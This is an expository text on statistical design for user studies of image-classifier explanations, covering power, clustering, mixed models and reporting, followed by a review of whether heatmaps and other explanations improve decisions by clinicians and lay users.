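If the true difference between two explanations is 10 points, a study with groups of 50 will produce a significant result only about 38% of the time. The observed difference must be at least 12 points to be significant, so every significant result exaggerates the effect. Because such a study usually misses a 10-point difference, a non-significant result doesn't show that the two explanations are equally good.

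The problem is more serious for the most important question in an agreement task, which is whether an explanation widens the gap between the two acceptance rates. In HIVE's ProtoTree study, overall accuracy had a standard deviation of 15.2 points. The gap is twice the difference between accuracy and 50%, so its standard deviation was about 30 points. GradCAM on birds had a gap of 5.2 points. A researcher who compared it with a control group that couldn't tell right predictions from wrong ones at all, with 50 people per group, would detect GradCAM's advantage only about 14% of the time.

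Comparing one group's score with chance takes fewer people than comparing two groups, because the chance score is known exactly. If the *SD* is 30 points, 50 people are enough to detect a score about 12 points above chance.

Making many comparisons in one paper also increases the risk of a false positive. In the distinction and output-prediction tasks alone, Kim and colleagues compared 26 results with random guessing, and counted each as significant if *p* was below 0.05. Pardyl and colleagues used Holm's correction in their study of DisParQ. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value that exceeds its threshold.

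One of HIVE's results, the above-chance accuracy with BagNet on misclassified bird photographs, would no longer be statistically significant after Holm's correction. The published mean and standard deviation give a *p*-value of about 0.02, but with four distinction results for misclassified photographs, the correction would require 0.0125 or less.

### Few answers make coarse scores

HIVE's participants usually judged five photographs of each kind, so each person's score could only be a multiple of 20%. In the ProtoPNet distinction task, they judged four, so scores could only be multiples of 25%. With five answers, chance alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points.

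More answers per person reduce this part of the variation but not the real differences between people. If τ is the standard deviation of people's true rates, *p* the average rate and *k* the number of answers, the variance of the observed scores is:

$$\tau^2 + \frac{p(1-p) - \tau^2}{k}$$

For correct predictions in the GradCAM agreement study on birds, the observed standard deviation was 21.5 points. The formula gives a τ of only about 9, so most of the variation was due to chance. If each person judged 20 correct predictions instead of five, the standard deviation would fall to about 13, and the researcher would need just over a third as many people.

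In the GradCAM distinction task, for birds the classifier had classified correctly, the standard deviation was 33.3 points and τ was about 30. Asking each person for 20 answers would reduce the standard deviation only to about 31, so recruiting more people would help more. A pilot study can show which case applies. Longer sessions also tire people, especially with prototype explanations.

### Photographs are a sample too

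Answers about the same photograph tend to be alike, because some birds are easy to judge and others mislead nearly everyone. In HIVE, five people saw each set of photographs, so their scores were not fully independent.

Kim and colleagues used *t*-tests on participants' average scores. Averaging deals with the fact that each person gave several answers, but the test still treats the 50 averages as unrelated. If a share ρ of the variance comes from differences between the sets, and *m* people see each set, the true variance of the overall average is larger than the test assumes by a factor of:

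$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

If a quarter of the variance comes from the sets, then with five people per set the factor is 2, and the 50 participants provide only as much information as 25 independent ones. A researcher could calculate the actual share from the individual answers, but not from HIVE's published averages.

This matters most when comparing a score with guessing. If two groups judge the same photographs, a bird that is hard for everyone lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. That difference can still depend on which birds are shown, because an explanation may help with some birds and not with others.

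The easiest remedy is to use more photographs. A program can produce a thousand GradCAM heatmaps as easily as a hundred, so each participant could see a different set of photographs. Borycki and colleagues came close to this by drawing the photographs for each question at random.

The DisParQ study shows how using few items can make a comparison between methods uncertain. Its 120 participants each judged seven prototypes from each of three methods. The survey had three versions, each seen by 40 people, so the study covered only 21 prototypes per method. Pardyl and colleagues report that the odds of matching a prototype correctly were 1.5 times as high with DisParQ as with PIP-Net (*p* < 0.0001). Their calculation accounts for repeated answers from the same person, but not for the choice of prototypes. If the difficulty of prototypes varied with a standard deviation of 20 points, choosing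 a different 21 for each method would typically shift the difference between two methods by about 6 points. DisParQ's lead was 9 points. The study used the same images for all three methods, which would reduce the shift somewhat.

### A model that includes people and photographs

A logistic mixed model handles both kinds of repetition. It uses every answer separately instead of averaging them. Let *P* be the probability that participant *i* accepts the prediction for photograph *j*. *C* is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. *E* is 1 if the participant sees the explanation and 0 if they are in the control group. The model is:

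$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C_j + \beta_2 E_i + \beta_3 C_j E_i + u_{0i} + u_{1i}C_j + w_{0j} + w_{1j}E_i$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of acceptance. The four β terms describe the average participant and photograph:

- β₀ sets how readily the control group accepts incorrect predictions.
- β₁ is how much more readily the control group accepts correct ones.
- β₂ is how much the explanation changes acceptance of incorrect predictions.
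- β₃, the interaction, is how much the explanation changes people's ability to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

The *u* terms allow participants to differ in how readily they accept predictions and how well they discriminate. The *w* terms allow photographs to differ in how convincing their predictions are and how much the explanation changes this. In the model, all these differences follow normal distributions with a mean of zero.

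The acceptance rates from Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen's study of dog breeds illustrate the β terms. The control group accepted 75.1% of correct predictions and 58.3% of incorrect ones, so β₁ is ln(0.751/0.249) − ln(0.583/0.417), or 0.77. For people who saw GradCAM heatmaps, the rates were 77.9% and 60.5%, so β₂ is 0.09 and β₃ is 0.07, both close to zero. For nearest neighbours, β₂ is 0.37 and β₃ is −0.12, so people accepted more incorrect predictions without getting better at telling them from correct ones. These values come from averages and omit the *u* and *w* terms, because estimating those would require the individual answers.

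A positive β₃ is evidence that an explanation helps people discriminate. If *z*(*P*) replaces the log-odds on the left side of the equation, β₃ is the change in d′ (sensitivity). In a distinction task, *P* is instead the probability of choosing the right class, and *C* is 1 if the classifier was right about the photograph. β₂ then measures how much the explanation helps when the classifier is wrong, and β₃ measures how much more it helps when the classifier is right.

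Statistical software accepts such models in a short notation. *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026), for example, fits Score ~ Domain × Instruction + (1 | Participant), where the last term gives each person their own starting level. An agreement study also needs a term for photographs:

accept ~ correct × explanation + (1 + correct | participant) + (1 + explanation | photograph)

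With five answers of each kind per person, the software may fail to estimate every term. The researcher should decide in advance which terms to drop first, and keep at least a separate intercept for each participant and each photograph. The simple power formula doesn't cover this model either. Instead, the researcher can use pilot data to simulate several hundred studies and count how often a β₃ of the size they hope to find is detected. The simulation will also show when adding photographs would help more than adding people.

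### Reading published spreads

A figure after a ± sign can measure several things. The table shows the value to expect for each if accuracy is 70% and 50 people each give five answers.

| What the figure describes | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | √(*p*(1 − *p*)) | 46 points |
| Participants' scores | At least about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*) | 20 points or more |
| Uncertainty of the average (standard error) | *SD* of participants' scores divided by √*n* | 2.9 points or more |

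Borycki and colleagues list EPIC's results beside HIVE's in one table, but the standard deviations measure different things. For correct predictions on birds, EPIC's accuracy is 61.1% ± 48.7 and GradCAM's is 72.4% ± 21.5. EPIC's standard deviations describe single answers, since they all fit the formula for answers scored right or wrong, which for birds gives √(0.611 × 0.389) = 0.487. They follow from the averages and don't show how much participants differed. The HIVE figures, from Kim and colleagues, describe differences between participants. Calculated in EPIC's way, GradCAM's standard deviation would be 44.7, close to EPIC's.

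Mixing the two also distorts any later calculation. A researcher who planned a study using 48.7 as the standard deviation of participants' scores would conclude that detecting a 10-point difference takes about 370 people per group, rather than the 73 calculated with 21.5.

In the same table, InfoDisent's accuracy for correct predictions on ImageNet is 60.2% ± 9.0. If each person answered 20 questions, all about correct predictions, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points between participants, and with fewer such questions it would be larger. The ± 9.0 may therefore measure something else, such as differences between questions, and readers should check before comparing it with the others.

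### Reporting checklist

Preregistration means publishing the plan, with a date, before collecting any data. It prevents a researcher from choosing the most flattering outcome or exclusion rule afterwards. A paper reporting an agreement or distinction study should include:

- the preregistered hypothesis, main outcome, sample size, exclusion rules and statistical model, with any later changes
- the platform, dates, filters, pay and participants' expertise
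- the attention checks, the safeguards against AI-generated answers, and the number of people excluded by each
- the number of photographs, how the researchers chose them, how many each person judged and how many people saw each one
- the difference the study could detect with 80% power, and the standard deviation behind that calculation
- separate results for correct and incorrect predictions, with the number of answers behind each
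- in an agreement task, both acceptance rates as well as d′ and *c*
- a confidence interval for each main comparison, from an analysis that allows for both participants and photographs
- what every ± figure measures
- the individual answers, without names or other identifying details, and the code for the analysis.

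## Whether explanations improve real decisions

A radiologist looking at an X-ray already has an opinion about it, so bad advice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. HIVE's participants faced little of this risk, because without the explanations they could only have guessed.

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* reports that wrong AI results made radiologists much less accurate when they looked for lung cancer on chest X-rays. Without AI, they missed 2.7% of abnormal cases. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on the experimental condition. Their false-alarm rate rose from 51.4% without AI to at least 80.5% when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality.

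The two HIVE tasks leave out other parts of a real decision. Real users can see the class names, so they can combine the explanation with what they know. They may also see the model's confidence, which could make the explanation unnecessary. They encounter errors at the model's natural rate, and some mistakes have worse consequences for them than others. An explanation could therefore do well in HIVE but add nothing in practice, or do badly and still help an expert.

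### Team accuracy

Team accuracy is the accuracy of the final decisions a person makes with the model's help. Let *p* be the share of cases the model gets right. Let *a* be the share of those cases in which the person's final decision is also right, and *b* the share of the model's mistakes that the person corrects. Then:

$$\text{team accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

An explanation passes a strict test if the person using it is more accurate than both the person alone and the model alone. To beat the model, the person has to correct more wrong answers than they spoil right ones:

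$$(1-p)\,b > p\,(1-a)$$

Suppose an app names 80 of 100 birds correctly. A birdwatcher who keeps 76 of the 80 correct answers and corrects 6 of the 20 mistakes ends up with 82 right. Another who corrects 6 mistakes but keeps only 72 of the correct answers ends up with 78, two fewer than if they had accepted every answer.

Accuracy in an agreement task is not the same as team accuracy, even after adjusting for how often the model is wrong, because a person can reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one. When a doctor has to decide only whether a patient has a disease, rejecting the wrong answer gives the right one. But when a bird could belong to any of 200 species, the person still has to identify it after rejecting the model's answer.

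Passing the strict test doesn't prove that the explanation helped, so researchers still need a control group that sees only the predictions. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) describes an earlier review by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that people who received AI advice with explanations did better than people without any AI, but no better than people who received AI advice without explanations.

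An explanation can be useful even if the person using it is less accurate than the model alone. If a hospital requires a doctor to make every diagnosis, an explanation is worth having if it makes the doctor more accurate than seeing only the model's prediction would. But if the model would still do better by itself, the hospital should know how much accuracy it loses by requiring a doctor to decide.

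### What 68 heatmap studies found

Müller reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps. Of the 47 that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 26 found a positive effect, 14 found a negative effect and 33 found no effect. The numbers add up to more than 47 because a study could find different effects in different conditions. These counts don't show how large the effects were, and only 36 of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis.

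When people had to classify the image themselves, heatmaps usually helped only if the model was right, so they raised *a* in the formula but not *b*. This can improve team accuracy, but it doesn't help people catch the model's mistakes, the usual reason for showing an explanation.

Heatmaps were most consistently useful for finding faults in the model. In some experiments, people who saw heatmaps were less likely to recommend a biased model for sale and more likely to recommend one that worked normally. Professional developers told interviewers that heatmaps helped them work out which features a model relied on. A heatmap may therefore be more useful for deciding whether to deploy a bird classifier than for identifying a particular bird.

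Heatmaps did worse in 76% of the 25 studies that compared them with an extended version or another kind of explanation. I am cautious about that figure because about half of the publications in the review ran their user study to evaluate a new technique, and researchers have an interest in showing that their own technique performs better.

### Studies with doctors

Only six of Müller's 68 studies involved experts in the subject of the images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of these, 33 involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

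Of the 34 studies that directly measured diagnostic decisions, 23 were counted as positive. This count probably overstates the benefit of explanations, because it includes an experiment by Jin and colleagues in which nearly all the improvement came from the AI's prediction. In that experiment, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with the prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad heatmap as well.

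| What the neurosurgeons saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The scan | 82.5% |
| The scan and the AI's prediction | 87.7% |
| The scan, the prediction and a heatmap | 88.5% |

The last step, adding the heatmap, gave about seven more correct answers over 875 readings, which is not statistically significant. The heatmaps changed some decisions, but 31% of the changes were wrong. Someone who compared only the first and last rows would see a gain of six points for the AI with heatmaps and might not notice that the heatmaps contributed less than one point.

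*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a clearer benefit. It compared the decisions 76 dermatologists made with AI support alone and with AI support plus explanations. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations (*p* = 0.013). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas they recognised and the share of harmless lesions they cleared.

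Individual dermatologists varied widely around the average. With explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. If explanations had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would occur about 8% of the time. The evidence for a benefit therefore depends on how much individuals changed as well as how many improved. The study is still some of the better evidence that explanations can help experts, because the comparison group also had the AI's predictions.

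The kind of explanation may have mattered. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes a design that two dermatologists helped develop. They disliked rainbow-coloured heatmaps, which covered the lesion and forced them to switch between two pictures. The researchers instead combined text with marked regions and an assessment of the classifier's confidence. If the accuracy study used the same design, some of its gain could come from the confidence information. Testing this would require a group that saw only the prediction and the confidence.

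More detailed AI support doesn't reliably improve diagnoses. In a breast cancer study covered by Ud Din and colleagues, 28 clinicians received increasingly detailed support, from confidence scores to maps of the tumour's location. Their diagnoses were less accurate with the detailed versions than with the simplest one. In another study, 16 orthopaedists did no better when coloured heatmaps accompanied the AI's predictions.

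Very few studies have followed doctors treating real patients. In one, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with GradCAM heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. Another study, of carotid artery narrowing in ultrasound videos, found a significant improvement across three medical centres. The two studies differ in specialty, images and explanation, so it is hard to say why only one found an improvement.

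Experiments on a screen may not predict either result. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students viewed X-rays on their own devices and couldn't return to an earlier image in the same examination. Their accuracy was lower than the researchers expected. On a hospital monitor, an explanation might be less useful because people could see the problem for themselves, or more useful because they could check the region it marks.

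### When the advice is wrong

A study of experts should separate correct from incorrect advice, as HIVE does, because average accuracy can hide what happens when the model is wrong. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) did this with mammograms in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*. Radiologists made the correct diagnosis 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct, but 28% when it was incorrect.

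If these rates held in practice, a radiologist working with a model that is right 90% of the time would be right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 78% plus 0.1 × 28%). The pair would beat the model alone only if the model's accuracy were below 56%. The study may not describe ordinary practice, where radiologists have more information about the patient, but it shows that the strict test is hard to pass, because people have to resist wrong advice much more often without rejecting much more of the right advice.

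In a study of 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps didn't reduce reliance on incorrect AI suggestions, with or without numerical information. Ud Din and colleagues describe the study as the largest experiment of its kind that they found. The radiologists consulted the heatmaps frequently, often before looking at the AI's suggestion. The researchers had designed the explanations by hand, so a poor explanation algorithm can't account for the result.

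An eye-tracking study offers one possible reason. It found that physicians paid no more attention to an explanation when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. This is understandable, because they had no reason to look harder unless they already suspected a mistake.

Of the 51 studies in the review, only six explicitly measured whether explanations made doctors' decisions safer, for example by including cases the AI had got wrong. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

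### Whether heatmaps reveal errors that confidence misses

A heatmap can help someone catch a mistake only if it looks different when the model is wrong. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested, without human readers, whether a simple property of the heatmap could identify errors better than the model's confidence does.

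They trained two classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, on chest X-rays from one American hospital. They then tested both on 25,554 X-rays from that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Vietnam. Each classifier checked each X-ray for up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, which gave 303,768 decisions per model. The main analysis covered cases where a model reported a finding. Depending on the model and site, 47% to 66% of these findings were false alarms.

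For each decision, they measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heat that falls on the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

If the chest covers half the image and contains 80% of the heat, *E* is 1.6. A heatmap spread evenly over the whole image has an *E* of 1. If the model made mistakes by relying on irrelevant areas, such as the edge of the picture, a low *E* should be a warning.

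The researchers measured how well a score detects errors by its area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct report scores higher than a randomly chosen false alarm. They first built an error detector from two measures of confidence: how far the model's output was above the threshold for reporting a finding, and how little the output changed when they flipped the X-ray. They then added *E* to the detector and compared the results.

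| Model | Training hospital | Second American hospital | Vietnamese hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |
| Vision transformer | 0.000 | +0.005 | +0.002 |

The table shows the change in AUC. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either model at any site. The convolutional network's detector got worse in Vietnam because the relationship it had learned at the training hospital was reversed there. Heatmaps concentrated on the chest were slightly more common among false alarms at the training hospital, but more common among correct reports in Vietnam.

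Confidence wasn't an excellent guide either, but it was more useful than *E*. In Vietnam, 56.6% of the convolutional network's reports were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced that share to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest *E* reduced it to 50.3%.

Chapagai and colleagues' explanation of the result is similar to the one for the pointing-game results for birds. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for a disease, and that evidence is usually in the chest, where real disease would be. A heatmap that falls on the lungs therefore isn't enough to reassure a reader, since heatmaps for false alarms usually fall there too.

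The study's scope is narrower than one might expect from the number of decisions. About 86% of them came from the training hospital, and the convolutional network reported only 480 findings at the second American hospital and 1,160 in Vietnam. *E* is also a crude measure, because it doesn't distinguish a heatmap on the diseased part of a lung from one on the healthy lung beside it. A radiologist might see nothing wrong at the marked spot and reject the report, but the study can't show how often this would happen.

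*E* may also contain some useful information about findings the models missed. When the researchers recalibrated the detector with data from each hospital, adding *E* raised the AUC for missed findings by up to 0.052. They hadn't planned this analysis, and the improvement required labelled X-rays from the new hospital, which they think would be better used to adjust the model's thresholds and confidence scores.

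A human version of the study would show radiologists the prediction and the model's confidence, and would also show half of them the heatmap. If the heatmap contains information that only trained radiologists can use, those who see it should catch more false alarms without rejecting more correct reports.

### Showing evidence for several candidates

A real app could set users a similar task to the distinction task by showing several possible answers with evidence for each. Unlike HIVE, an app can't guarantee that the right answer is among them, but it may not need to show many candidates to include it. One of the bird classifiers that Nguyen, Chen and colleagues used had the correct species among its ten most probable answers for 98.63% of photographs.

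In their study, seeing examples from several species made people more willing to reject the model's top prediction, including when it was correct. The study didn't measure team accuracy, because people could only accept or reject that prediction. In a follow-up where people chose among the five species, the display would pass the strict test only if they were right more than 88.59% of the time, which is the model's natural accuracy.

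The examples can also improve the classifier's answers without a person's involvement. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues trained a second network to predict whether two photographs show the same species. The program compares the user's photograph with the closest training image from each of the top ten species, then multiplies the classifier's probability for each species by the second network's score. Suppose the classifier gives clay-coloured sparrow 0.60 and Brewer's sparrow 0.25, but the second network scores the comparisons 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.18 and 0.225, so Brewer's sparrow moves to the top.

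Having a program compare the photograph with examples raised the best bird classifier's accuracy from 85.83% to 88.59%, but made classification about seven times slower. People working with the classifier therefore have a higher accuracy to beat. If the comparison is useful, a program may do it better than the people the examples are meant to help. Showing people the examples is worthwhile if they notice something the program doesn't, such as a field mark they know from experience.

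Medical researchers have tried similar interfaces. Ud Din and colleagues describe a "judicial" protocol that presents evidence for and against a diagnosis. Compared with a single prediction, it improved diagnostic accuracy and helped doctors match their trust to the AI's reliability. In another study, doctors saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. These were the two studies that found a safety benefit, possibly because doctors had to compare alternatives rather than look for reasons to agree.

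However, the first study had 10 participants and the second had 16. The reviewers consider an experiment with 118 people their strongest evidence for example-based explanations. Participants saw counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the model to give a different answer, and rated them above heatmaps for trust and satisfaction. But these participants were not medical experts, and people who like an explanation don't necessarily make better decisions with it. Interfaces that show alternatives are promising, but nobody has yet shown in a large study that they help experts beat both the model and their own unaided judgement.

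### What people want and what helps them

Doctors often value explanations that don't measurably help them. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, answers about practical usefulness were positive in 20 of the 22 studies that collected them, compared with two of six for safety. In one study, 27 ophthalmologists tended to overestimate how well they understood the AI's output.

HIVE's participants also wanted explanations. At the end of each session, Kim and colleagues asked them how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over the one they had just used. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, 8.2 for an automatic grocery checkout and 10.9 for a self-driving car. They answered after learning their scores, so they knew how little the explanations had helped them.

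Some participants gave good reasons. One wrote that, without an explanation, nobody could question or check the model if it was wrong. Others cared only about accuracy and would have switched for a one-point improvement.

But the figures probably don't measure the value of explanations alone. The table, from the supplementary material for *HIVE*, shows what participants in the six main agreement studies wanted for the high-risk use. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

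| Images | Method | Accuracy with explanations | Extra accuracy wanted | Accuracy wanted without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | GradCAM | 81.0% | 7.7 points | 88.7% |
| CUB | BagNet | 74.2% | 12.3 points | 86.5% |
| CUB | ProtoPNet | 79.9% | 9.4 points | 89.3% |
| CUB | ProtoTree | 81.7% | 5.1 points | 86.8% |
| ImageNet | GradCAM | 76.1% | 11.8 points | 87.9% |
| ImageNet | BagNet | 66.7% | 17.5 points | 84.2% |

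The extra accuracy varies from 5.1 to 17.5 points, but the totals all fall between 84% and 89%. Participants seem to have had a rough target for how accurate a model should be for a dangerous job, and asked for enough extra accuracy to reach it. BagNet started further below that target on ImageNet, so its 17.5 points don't mean that people valued its heatmaps more than three times as much as ProtoTree's prototypes. Such a target would also explain why the required accuracy rose with the risk.

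Participants' ratings of their own understanding were no better a guide to performance. After people saw their scores, the average rating fell from 3.8 to 3.4 in the agreement studies, but only from 3.8 to 3.7 in the distinction studies. Perhaps a score near 50% is more disappointing on yes-or-no questions than on questions with four options.

One participant felt confident weighing the positive and negative evidence in the heatmaps and was surprised to score little better than guessing. A researcher who had collected only ratings, before revealing the scores, would have concluded that people understood the explanations fairly well.

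Giving people a real choice would measure preference better. Participants could try both an 81% accurate bird classifier with heatmaps and an 85% accurate one without, then choose one for a final set of photographs and earn a bonus for each bird they identify correctly. The researcher could vary the second classifier's accuracy to find when people switch. The researcher could also assign some participants to each classifier at random, to compare the accuracy people give up for the explanations with what they gain from them.
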